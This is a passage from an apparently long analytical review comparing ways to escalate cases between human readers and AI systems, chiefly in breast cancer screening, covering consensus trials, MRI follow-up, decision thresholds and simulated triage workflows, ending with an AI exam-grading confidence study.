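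A stricter threshold for the panel would have removed the 449 women with the least suspicious flags from its caseload of 1,345, reducing recalls from 55 to 45 and cancers found from 11 to 10. Three versions with stricter thresholds at one or both stages still found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers than routine reading. They also reduced recalls by 2.9% to 5.6% and readings by 33% to 36%, again assuming a single extra reviewer.

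### Consensus decisions in Sweden and Germany

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any woman flagged by at least one of them went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) reports the outcomes of these discussions for each combination of flags.

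| Who flagged the woman | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as a share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

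The discussion recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but found half as many cancers among them. The gap was smaller for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of the AI-only recalls and 3% of the single-radiologist recalls, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The 623 recalls of women the AI had cleared found only 18 cancers, even though both radiologists had flagged more than half of these women.

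These figures suggest that reviewers demanded more evidence before acting on an AI flag, but they don't prove it. If the AI flagged a few cancers that were plain once pointed out and many marks that were obviously false, unbiased reviewers would also recall few of the flagged women, and many of those they recalled would have cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge another explanation besides bias, which is that the signs the AI picks up may be less obvious to radiologists.

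A better test would be to count the cancers that later appeared among the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and the reviewers had dismissed after discussion. If these women had many more cancers than the women whom only a radiologist had flagged, the reviewers were underrating the AI. Dembrower and colleagues planned to analyze interval cancers after the follow-up period.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, used a similar design with 15,356 women and a different AI. Subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers gives the outcomes for women whom only the AI flagged.

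| | Women reviewed after an AI flag | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 10 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 12 |

The German reviewers recalled these women about four times as often as the Swedish and Scottish reviewers did but found only slightly more cancers per 1,000. Recalling more freely does not seem to have uncovered many cancers that stricter reviewers would have dismissed. The evidence is weak, however, because the AI systems and their thresholds differed, and because the German rate is based on ten cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 per 1,000.

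The kind of cancer also affects how much a wrong dismissal matters. Nine of the ten German cancers were invasive, and all nine were hormone-sensitive with a low rate of cell division. Finding such a cancer one screening round late would probably do less harm than missing a fast-growing one.

### Reopened reports on emergency scans

Reviewers sided with the AI far more often in two American programmes that checked CT scans after a radiologist had reported on them. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes one that covered 111,674 emergency and other urgent scans over two and a half years. An AI checked the scans for bleeding inside the skull, neck fractures and blood clots in the lungs. The programme reopened a case if the radiologist had reported none of these, the AI rated one as highly probable, and nobody had looked at the AI's result. Software compared the written reports with the AI's output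 and emailed alerts to a quality team.

Forty-six scans met all three conditions. A second review confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26 of them (57%), and the radiologists corrected the record within 24 hours in 85% of those 26 cases. The programme therefore needed fewer than two reviews to find each missed diagnosis, compared with 122 in the Scottish screening service.

Much of this success is explained by including only cases where nobody had looked at the AI's result. This excluded cases where a radiologist had considered the AI's answer and rejected it, so the remaining cases were more likely to be simple oversights. The 57% therefore can't be used to predict who is right when a radiologist knowingly contradicts the AI. In the Massachusetts study of lung scans, radiologists had the AI's output while writing their reports, and the senior reviewer upheld all but two of the disputed reports.

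*Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes a similar check for lung nodules on 19,246 emergency scans. The check ran outside the normal reading process to avoid interrupting radiologists. The ICE Community reports that it prompted 50 second reviews, 34 of which led to an amended report. Twenty of those patients received instructions for new follow-up imaging.

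The results of both programmes depend on the second reviewer's judgment, whereas the screening studies confirmed cancers in the laboratory, but the contrast with mammography is too large for this difference alone to explain. A radiologist in a hurry can overlook bleeds and fractures, many of which are visible once someone points to them, so a reviewer can correct that kind of error without any new information.

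### Overlooked signs and invisible tumours

When reviewers dismiss correct AI flags in breast screening, they may be discarding useful signals, or the image may not yet contain anything a person could recognise as cancer. Training and more careful review could solve the first problem but would do little about the second, so the remedy depends on which is more common.

Reviewers discard some useful signals. The London arbitrators rejected 24 cancers where the AI's only marks were on the cancer itself, and the Scottish panel found four cancers that earlier arbitration had dismissed. In an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's but also dismissed 13 of its correct flags.

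The best evidence for invisible tumours comes from Norway. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examines mammograms taken two and four years before 61 women were diagnosed with cancer. For each woman, at least one of two AI models had ranked both mammograms in the riskiest 10%. On the mammograms from four years before diagnosis, one model had marked the place where the cancer later appeared in 26 of 43 women, and the other in 27 of 47.

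Two breast radiologists then examined the same images, knowing where each cancer had developed. Of the correctly marked mammograms from four years before diagnosis, they judged 89% to be normal or to show only vague signs that would probably not have justified a recall. For those from two years before, the figures were 89% for one model and 83% for the other. An arbitrator who didn't know where the cancers would develop could hardly have done better.

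Recalling women based on the AI alone would not solve the problem, because about 93% of the mammograms it rated in the riskiest 10% did not involve cancer. The study was small, though, and two of its authors did the reviewing. It covered only cancers found at screening, and cancers that appear between screening rounds may look different.

Studies of interval cancers do find more visible signs. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, summarises a 2021 Swedish study in which an AI gave its highest risk score to 143 interval cancers. Looking back, radiologists saw at least minimal signs in 96 of them, and the review reports that the AI had correctly located 83 that screening could potentially have detected. However, "minimal signs" can include findings too vague to justify a recall.

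Other reviews counted how many interval cancers showed visible signs on screening mammograms, whether or not an AI had flagged them. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found visible signs in 31% of 119 Swiss cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classified 17% of 46 cases as plainly missed and another 22% as showing subtle but significant signs.

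In London, 48 of the dismissed women had at least one cancer that the AI had marked. If 31% to 39% of these cancers were recognisable, better arbitration could have prevented roughly 15 to 19 of the 48 dismissals. With the Norwegian proportions of 11% to 17%, it could have prevented only five to eight. The true number may be higher, since some of the 48 women may have had cancers that the original screening caught, which must have been visible. Even so, most of the 93 dismissals probably came from wrong marks or from tumours that nobody could have confirmed on the mammogram, and a smaller number from poor judgment.

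### Information that could change the decision

Earlier mammograms make it much easier to reject false alarms. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI models both ranked in the riskiest 5%, from women who remained free of cancer for six years. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. The radiologists rated 93% of the examinations as normal when they had earlier mammograms to compare, but only 58% when they didn't. In Norway's programme, any rating other than normal would have sent the woman to a consensus discussion.

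The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so the experiment measured only the benefit of comparing with earlier images. In the London study, such comparisons also contributed to about half of the wrongly dismissed flags. Warren and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues both suggest including earlier mammograms in the AI's own analysis. Its flags would then take account of what had changed, and reviewers could no longer reject one simply because the AI had not analysed the previous images.

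More informative marks might also help. The London arbitrators saw the same kind of box whether the AI's confidence was very high or only just over its threshold. Warren and colleagues propose showing each box's confidence value and type of abnormality, and reducing the number of false boxes. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that a mark on the same spot in both standard views of the breast could count for more than a mark in one view. One of their models correctly marked both views in 18 of 43 women four years before diagnosis.

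An AI system can correctly suspect cancer but mark the wrong location. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the Google system marked the correct breast for 88% of the future interval cancers it flagged, but the precise lesion for only 58%. An arbitrator who finds nothing in the marked area and dismisses the case may therefore be rejecting a justified suspicion about the rest of the breast. Location errors may be more common in women who have had breast surgery or have a biopsy clip. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, in such women, the AI marked the wrong region in seven of the ten interval cancers to which it had given a raised score.

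Researchers have studied clinical history less. In Scotland, the panel attributed 2.6% of its dismissals to scars or other changes from surgery and 1.6% to an earlier assessment that had found no cancer in the same area. History explained far fewer false alarms than earlier images did. It could also make a faint mark more worrying, for example if a woman has a strong family history of breast cancer. None of these screening studies varied how much history the reviewers received, so the size of either effect is unknown.

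Reviewers also need to know how their past decisions turned out. After the London study, 15 of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications. Feedback on confirmed cancers could show them which of the AI's marks deserve more trust. But this feedback would be slow, because many of the cancers they dismissed were found only at the next screening three years later.

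Warren and colleagues also raise the possibility of recalling a woman directly, without arbitration, when the AI is very confident. Reviewers could then no longer dismiss the cancers it flags most confidently, but they also couldn't stop its most confident false alarms. The threshold would have to be much stricter than the one used in London, where arbitrators correctly rejected about 25 flags on healthy women for every cancer they dismissed.

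## Sending disputed cases for a further test

A third reader can correct a colleague's lapse but can't see a tumour that the image doesn't show. Most of the early cancers that AI marked in the Norwegian study were invisible on the mammogram or too vague to justify a recall. A different kind of test might have found some of them, because it adds information. For example, dense breast tissue hides tumours on a mammogram but doesn't make MRI with an injected contrast agent less sensitive (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*).

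A test's accuracy determines how far its result should shift the odds of disease. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. A woman with a 1.3% chance of cancer would have an 11% chance after a positive result and a 0.15% chance after a negative one. Another reader's opinion would shift the odds as much only if that reader were equally accurate and made errors independent of the earlier readers' errors, which is unlikely when they all look at the same image.

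### The threshold approach

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out the standard way to decide whether a test is worth doing. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher *test-treatment threshold*. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that the method also works for decisions other than treatment, such as referral to a higher level of care. In breast screening, the decision could be whether to do a biopsy, and the test could be a scan.

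Let *B* be the benefit of acting when disease is present and *H* the harm of acting when it is absent. With no test available, the doctor should act if the probability of disease is above *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). For a test that costs nothing, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive both thresholds from *B*, *H* and the test's accuracy. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, add a term for the harm of the test itself. If *T* stands for that harm, and doctors weigh only expected outcomes, the thresholds are:

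- testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × *H* + *T*) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × *H* + sensitivity × *B*)
- test-treatment threshold = (specificity × *H* − *T*) ÷ (specificity × *H* + (1 − sensitivity) × *B*)

With the earlier losses of 50 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, here an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy without a prior scan is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 2%. If a scan with 90% sensitivity and specificity were free, doctors should use it when the chance is between 0.22% and 15%. At the lower limit, a positive result raises the chance to 2%, and at the upper limit, a negative result lowers it to 2%. Outside those limits, the result could not change the decision.

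The scan's cost and harm narrow the range from both ends. The range is 0.35% to 14% if they count as a loss of 0.06, and 1.6% to 5.1% if they count as a loss of 0.6. Above a loss of about 0.78, the scan is never worth doing.

### Which flags justify a test

The table applies these two ranges to the earlier calculation for 100,000 screened women. It treats the two scans as equally accurate, so they differ only in cost.

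| Who flagged the woman | Chance of cancer | Cheap scan available | Expensive scan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05% | No action | No action |
| AI only | 1.3% | Scan | No action |
| Radiologist only | 4.7% | Scan | Scan |
| Both | 57% | Biopsy | Biopsy |

When only the AI flags a case, the cheap scan is justified but the expensive one narrowly is not. A scan with 95% sensitivity would make little difference, since it lowers the testing threshold only to 1.5%. The probabilities estimated from the Singapore data (1.4%, 2.7% and 26%) lead to the same decisions.

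The results differ in Swedish screening data from Dembrower and colleagues, where doctors found cancer in 1.0% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and in 0.5% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Both groups would qualify for the cheap scan but not the expensive one. These percentages are minimums, because reviewers dismissed most of the women without further tests.

Ultrasound is one of the cheaper further tests. In the Japanese J-START trial, adding it to mammography for women in their forties raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and roughly halved interval cancers, according to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. The trial did not select women for ultrasound based on disagreement, so it does not show how many cancers ultrasound would find in disputed cases.

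The thresholds depend heavily on the losses, which people assess very differently. De Rooij and colleagues report a calculated threshold of 2% to 3% for treating one form of tuberculosis, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The formulas also assume that a test gives a fixed yes or no. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this assumption leads to too little testing when results are graded, because a doctor can choose a different cut-off for a patient who was more likely to be ill before the test.

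### The ScreenTrustMRI trial

A programme can also reserve an expensive test for the women with the highest AI scores. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, tested this in women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. Salim and colleagues ran their own AI system, AISmartDensity, on 59,354 mammograms. The 4,103 women with the highest scores (6.9%) were eligible. The hospital invited 3,821 of them, and 1,315 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to have an MRI and 652 to a comparison group without one.

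Doctors found cancer in 36 of the 559 women who had the scan, a rate of 64 cancers per 1,000 scans (95% interval 47 to 88).

| Radiologists' reading of the MRI | Women | Cancer | Benign biopsy | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 464 | 0 | 0 | 464 |
| Probably benign | 54 | 7 | 24 | 23 |
| Suspicious | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the cancers were invasive, and only three had spread to the lymph nodes. DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density, found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. Selecting women by AI score therefore seems to have found nearly four times as many cancers per scan, though this compares different trials in different countries.

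Doctors could not go straight to biopsy because these women had clear mammograms, which gave no target for the needle. The 6.4% cancer rate would otherwise have suggested doing so, since it was above the upper threshold for the expensive scan in the example. The MRI raised or lowered suspicion and also showed where to take the sample. When doctors need a scan to find the biopsy site, only the lower threshold matters.

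Salim and colleagues estimate that the 36 cancers are 63% of those that would otherwise have appeared between screenings or at the next round in the whole population from which the scanned women came. This estimate is probably too high. When they tested the score on past records, it selected 8% of women, of whom at most 29 per 1,000 had a cancer that was found within about three years. That is at most 2.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about a third of the seven per 1,000 that Salim and colleagues expected.

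Data from the comparison group will give a better answer. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers after 27 months, including all interval cancers. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, said the team had submitted those results for publication on 13 April 2026.

### Disagreement and risk in the AI's score

ScreenTrustMRI only partly tested disagreement as a trigger for MRI. The radiologists had cleared every woman and the AI had ranked her highly, but the AI's score combined three models. The first estimates the risk that a woman without cancer will develop it within five years. The second estimates how difficult her mammogram is to read, and so how easily it could hide a tumour. Only the third checks for signs of existing cancer, as the radiologists had. A woman could therefore qualify for an MRI even if neither the third model nor the radiologists found cancer on her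 mammogram.

In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the score for risk or hidden tumours was higher than the score for cancer signs. The other 20 cases are closer to true disagreements, although the AI's score for cancer signs may have been too low to count as a flag in ordinary screening. In the past records, the cancer-signs model alone predicted cancer about as well as the full score, so a trigger based only on disagreement might work nearly as well, but the trial did not test one.

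The trial also did not establish how many of the cancers required an MRI to detect. Some of the mammograms looked subtly suspicious in hindsight, and Salim and colleagues plan to have radiologists reread all the trial's examinations. If the radiologists would recall many of the women with cancer, a second look at the mammograms could replace some of the MRI scans.

### Biopsies and laboratory tests in other fields

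Prostate biopsies test disputed imaging findings more directly. In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, radiologists chose 72 suspicious areas for biopsy in 35 men. The radiologist and the AI had both marked 28 of these areas, and 43% of the 28 contained clinically significant cancer. The AI alone had marked another 23, which the radiologist then agreed were worth sampling, and four of them (17%) contained significant cancer. Three of those four men also had significant cancer in an area the radiologist had marked, so the extra biopsies changed the diagnosis for one man.

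Cancer of any kind was more common in areas marked only by the AI than in those marked only by the radiologist, but significant cancer was not. Some of the additional cancers might therefore never have harmed the patient. Prostate biopsy can cause pain, bleeding and serious infection. These men were having biopsies anyway, so sampling another area added relatively little risk, but a man who had a biopsy only because of the AI would face the full risk of the procedure.

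Rechecking disputed cases can also reveal no missed cancers. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, an AI marked 34 prostate biopsy slides as suspicious after a pathologist had called them benign. None contained a missed cancer, but when two reviewers looked again, at least one changed the diagnosis to abnormal glands on about half of the slides, which can prompt further tests. The slides came from 28 men, 23 of whom already had cancer in another sample, so another positive result would often have made little difference to their diagnosis.

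TB screening shows how many further tests a broad AI trigger could require. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* covers 93,319 chest X-rays from health centres in Yichang, China. Subtracting its published totals from one another gives the following groups.

| Who flagged the X-ray | X-rays | TB cases | Share with TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 638 | 70 | 11% |
| AI only | 12,877 | 159 | 1.2% |
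| Radiologist only | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 79,763 | 44 | 0.06% |

Testing everyone flagged by the AI alone would mean about 81 tests for each TB case in the group. De Rooij and colleagues give rapid molecular tests a sensitivity of 73% to 91% and a specificity of 96% to 98%. At those rates, the tests would detect 116 to 145 of the 159 cases and give false positives for about 250 to 510 people without TB.

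Whether a 1.2% chance justifies a test depends on the patient. One study in the review by de Rooij and colleagues inferred thresholds from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For outpatients who might have TB in the lungs, the testing threshold was 0.92% for unstable patients and 6.2% for stable ones. By that standard, a 1.2% chance justifies testing only the unstable patient.

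Testing only the disputed cases can also reduce the number of tests. Pathologists examine nearly all the small growths, or polyps, that doctors remove during colonoscopy, although more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less must be removed to prevent one bowel cancer, according to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. *A9 IMPLEMENTATION STRATEGIES TO OPTIMIZE DIAGNOSTIC ACCURACY OF COMPUTER-ASSISTED OPTICAL POLYP DIAGNOSIS* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) studied a rule that skips the laboratory when the AI and the doctor agree on the type of polyp. Disputed polyps get only the examination they would have had anyway. The risk is in the cases where the AI and the doctor agree, especially if the doctor sees the AI's answer first and defers to it.

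### False alarms, overdiagnosis and scarce scans

In ScreenTrustMRI, 95 women needed follow-up after their MRI, and doctors found no cancer in 59 of them. Biopsies were benign in 35. For the other 24, doctors could not find the suspicious area again to biopsy it, so the protocol called for more scans after 6, 12 and 24 months, and some women faced two years of uncertainty. All of these women had originally had a clear mammogram.

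Some of the 36 women with cancer may have been harmed by *overdiagnosis*, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 women, more than twice the 29 per 1,000 in the past records. The volunteers may have had a higher risk, and some tumours would have surfaced after more than three years, but others might never have caused symptoms. If the MRI group still has more cancers in total than the comparison group after many years, the excess will suggest overdiagnosis. But interval cancers fell by half among women invited to MRI in DENSE, which suggests MRI also finds cancers that would soon have caused symptoms.

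Salim and colleagues estimate that the AI-guided scans cost about as much per cancer found as ordinary mammography, assuming that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. The trial needed about 16 scans per cancer, which would cost as much as 155 mammograms, while Swedish screening finds roughly one cancer per 200 mammograms. This comparison leaves out the cost of the biopsies and repeat scans.

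Shortages of MRI machines and trained staff limit further testing, as does cost. Each trial scan took 12 minutes, so scanning all 4,103 eligible women would have taken about 820 hours, not counting preparation. Tsai and colleagues, who suggested MRI for disputed rectal tumours, cite long waits for MRI as one reason hospitals rely on CT.

Scanning a larger group also tends to reduce the yield per scan. RSNA (2025) reports how many interval cancers another AI score would have identified in past records. Its figures imply about 12 interval cancers per 1,000 scans if a programme scanned the 5% of women with the highest scores, and 8.5 per 1,000 if it scanned the top 20%.

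A human review before the test can greatly reduce the number of tests. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a screening service where an AI acted as an extra reader after two humans. Reviewers examined about 2,600 cases the AI had flagged, recalled 70 more women and found 24 more cancers. Before routine use, the service made its threshold stricter to match the staff available. One in three of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 16 MRI scans in ScreenTrustMRI. But reviewers who look only at the mammogram will tend to dismiss women whose tumours are not visible on it, and those women have the most to gain from an MRI.

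## Disagreement, confidence or both, compared on the same cases

Human-AI disagreement and low AI confidence both identify cases with more errors than average. The evidence for each comes mostly from separate studies, with different patients, AI systems and reviewers, so it can't show which is the better trigger for escalating a case. A fair comparison would apply both triggers to the same cases, escalate the same number with each, and have the same reviewers assess all the escalated cases.

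A comparison of the two triggers would also have to count the first human readings that the disagreement trigger requires. If a human and an AI disagree on 13% of cases and a second human reads those, the programme needs 1.13 human readings per case. With the same number of readings, a programme that lets the AI decide its confident cases could have two people read 56% of the caseload. Counting only the second readings therefore favours the disagreement trigger, unless the law or the programme's own policy requires a person to read every case anyway.

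Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, each with an independent human reading and an AI confidence score, and can review 1,000 of them. It could choose cases where the human and the AI disagree, adjusting the AI's threshold to get 1,000 disagreements, or it could choose the 1,000 cases where the AI is least confident. If 600 cases are on both lists, they can't favour either method, so the comparison depends on the other 800, 400 from each list. Reviewers would read these in random order without knowing which method chose them. The better method is the one whose 400 reviews prevent more harm, after subtracting any harm from errors the reviewers introduce.

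### Two workflows on the same women

The closest published comparison is *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* (Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues, 2022). Tomosynthesis combines several X-rays into a stack of thin image slices, which take longer to read than a mammogram. The researchers used past examinations of 14,772 women in Malmö, Sweden, 157 of whom had a cancer found at screening or before the next round. Two radiologists had read each examination.

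In the simulated triage workflow, an AI cleared women who scored 3 or less out of 10, and two radiologists read the rest. In the other workflow, one radiologist read every examination and the AI replaced the second reader. Women whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion.

| | Human readings | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 29,544 | 1,653 | 532 | 127 |
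| One radiologist, no AI | 14,772 | 1,183 | 431 | 115 |
| AI triage, two radiologists for the rest | 14,920 | 1,190 | 415 | 121 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 14,772 | 1,651 | 561 | 120 |

The two AI workflows needed almost the same number of readings and found almost the same number of cancers. Triage led to 146 fewer recalls, but the gap would be 26 without one assumption. In the second workflow, the AI sent 424 women to discussion whose cases had not been discussed in real life, so nobody knew what the radiologists would have decided. Dahlblom and colleagues assumed that those with scores in the top 2% of the whole population would have been recalled, which added 120 recalls and no cancers.

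The difference in discussions was a design choice, because the researchers set the AI's threshold to produce as many discussions as double reading had. They also did not count cancers found at the next screening round, so an AI flag on one of those would count as a false alarm.

Triage did slightly better, but Dahlblom and colleagues considered the workflow with one radiologist and the AI easier to introduce because a person would still read every examination. They cite a survey in which 84% of women said they would trust an AI combined with a human reader, while 59% said they would trust a computer alone.

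*Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger advantage for triage. The simulation used 18,421 mammograms from a Turkish screening programme, 105 of which involved cancer, and an AI that scores images up to 100. Scores of 1 or less counted as low risk and scores of at least 30.44 as positive. The recall rates in the table come from a meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

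| | Human readings | Recall rate | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 36,842 | 6.3% | 68 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 18,421 | 6.1% | 84 |
| The same, with a second radiologist for middle scores | 28,271 | 5.9% | 101 |
| AI triage, one radiologist for the rest | 11,245 | 4.5% | 100 |

The triage result seems to assume that the radiologist never misses a cancer. The AI gave 76 cancers a positive score and 24 a middle score, which add up to the 100 that triage is said to find. But the original radiologists had missed 14 of the 24 with middle scores. If the triage radiologist had also missed those 14, and the programme had recalled every woman with a positive score, triage would have found 86 cancers. That is only two more than the 84 found by one radiologist and the AI, a total that does appear to allow for human misses.

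The recall rates are also doubtful. Seker and colleagues report that 7.2% of the women flagged under triage had cancer, which implies a recall rate of about 7.5% instead of 4.5%. They also chose the AI's threshold on the mammograms they used to test it. Neither workflow that paired a single radiologist with the AI used disagreement to decide who needed a second reading. The extra readings in the third row went to women with middle scores, whatever the first radiologist had decided.

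### Thirteen studies pooled

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies of AI in screening, covering 1.03 million examinations. AI triage found about as many cancers as the usual human reading (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07) and reduced recalls by 11% (interval 4% to 18%). It also cut initial human readings by 44% to 70%. With AI as an independent reader, detection was also about the same as usual (ratio 0.98, interval 0.92 to 1.05), but the effect on recalls was uncertain, with an estimated rise of 12% and an interval from a 10% fall to a 39% rise.

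These results favour triage, but they come from different studies in different programmes, and the two intervals for recalls overlap. In a German study that used the AI as an independent reader, recalls rose from 13.4% to 25.5% because the researchers counted every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI as recalled and did not simulate arbitration.

The choice of threshold can affect results as much as the choice of workflow. Elhakim and colleagues simulated an AI as second reader on 257,671 Danish examinations, changing only the AI's threshold. Human double reading had recalled 2.7% of women and found 5.7 cancers per 1,000. With a threshold chosen to match radiologists' sensitivity, the recall rate was 3.4% and the detection rate was 5.5 per 1,000. With one chosen to match their specificity, the recall rate was 2.7% and the detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000.

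Triage also differs slightly from escalating on low confidence. It ranks women by their cancer score and sends those with the highest scores to radiologists, including women the AI rates as almost certain to have cancer. A confidence trigger would leave those women to the AI and escalate the ones with scores in the middle. In screening, both methods rank nearly all women in the same order, because when a calibrated probability of cancer is below 50%, a higher probability always means less certainty. The methods differ only for the few women with very high scores, for whom the Dutch strategy developed by Verboom's team let the AI order a recall by itself.

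The pooled triage group is also mixed. It includes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Detection rose from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000, with little change in recalls, but the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists on higher-scoring images. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing the right cases for a second reading from the benefit of the marks.

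### How simulated arbitration overrules the AI

Simulations of an AI as an independent reader have another flaw that directly affects the disagreement trigger. Researchers working with past records can't ask anyone to arbitrate when the first reader and the AI disagree, so they reuse decisions that people made at the time. Sharma and colleagues used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion, which in those cases agreed with the first reader's.

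Suppose two radiologists both cleared a woman with a small cancer that the AI flags. Because the radiologists agreed, there was no arbitration, so the simulation uses the second radiologist's recorded opinion that she is healthy. In this way, it overrides every AI flag on a woman both radiologists cleared, whether or not she has cancer, so its results omit any additional cancers the AI would have detected and any additional recalls it would have caused.

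The simulation counts the AI's misses. If the first reader and the AI both clear a woman whose cancer the second reader had caught, the case never reaches arbitration and the cancer is missed. The AI can add a cancer that the original screening missed only if the first reader had also flagged it and arbitrators had then dismissed it. At every centre Sharma and colleagues studied, detection with the AI was 97% to 99% of the level for human double reading. This method would tend to produce a small fall even with a very good AI.

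The flaw probably affected most of the disputes. Replacing the second reader with the AI nearly quadrupled the number of disputes, so most are unlikely to have a recorded arbitration. According to Sossavi and colleagues, two other studies in their meta-analysis used the same method.

It is somewhat too pessimistic to assume that arbitrators would dismiss all of the AI's correct flags on cancers that the original screening had missed. The London arbitrators in the study by Warren and colleagues dismissed about three-quarters of them.

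Simulations of automatic clearance avoid most of this problem. The women whom the AI doesn't clear keep the decisions that radiologists made, so the researchers have to assume very little. None of these screening studies directly tests disagreement against AI confidence with the same budget and the same reviewers. The studies of grading, question answering and peer review described below don't either, but they help show whether each signal contains information that the other lacks.

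### What each signal adds to the other

In principle, disagreement and confidence should work better together than either does alone. For example, in a task with two possible answers, a human might err on 20% of cases, while an AI is 95% sure of some answers and 60% sure of others. If the AI's confidence is well calibrated and its errors are independent of the human's, the odds rule from the case for disagreement gives the chance that each party is wrong.

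| | Human wrong | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree, AI 95% sure | 83% | 17% |
| They disagree, AI 60% sure | 27% | 73% |
| They agree, AI 60% sure | 14% | 14% |
| They agree, AI 95% sure | 1% | 1% |

A disagreement trigger escalates the top two rows, and a confidence trigger escalates the middle two. Which rows to review first depends on whose answer the organisation would otherwise act on. If it acts on the human's answer, the confident disputes, which a confidence trigger would skip, should come first because the human is wrong in 83% of them.

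If the organisation instead acts on whichever answer is more likely to be right, it follows the AI in disputes where the AI is confident and is wrong in 17% of them. It follows the human in disputes where the AI is unsure and is wrong in 27% of them, so these disputes should come first.

A study of exam grading gives some idea of how much a confidence trigger misses. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade scanned exam papers without access to the official marks. One set came from the camp that selects India's team for the International Physics Olympiad, where 26 candidates' papers contained 1,898 separately marked question parts. GPT-5.5 reported high confidence on 1,724 of these and did not flag them for human review, but its mark differed from the official one by more than a point on 87 of them.

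The paper's rounded percentages imply about 147 gaps of that size in the whole set. An examiner who reviewed only the 174 parts flagged by the confidence trigger would have found about 60 of them, compared with about 13 in 174 parts chosen at random. But the trigger missed most of the large gaps, and lowering its threshold could not easily have helped, because the AI had put all the other 1,724 parts in its highest confidence group.

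Comparing the AI's marks with a human's would have revealed all 147 gaps, but only because the study used the official marks as its reference standard. It would also have required someone to mark every paper first. The official marks were probably right in most of the disagreements, since a second examiner had checked them and candidates could discuss them with examiners, but the study had no independent way to confirm this. The gaps did not change the main outcome, because the AI's five highest-ranked candidates were the five the examiners chose.

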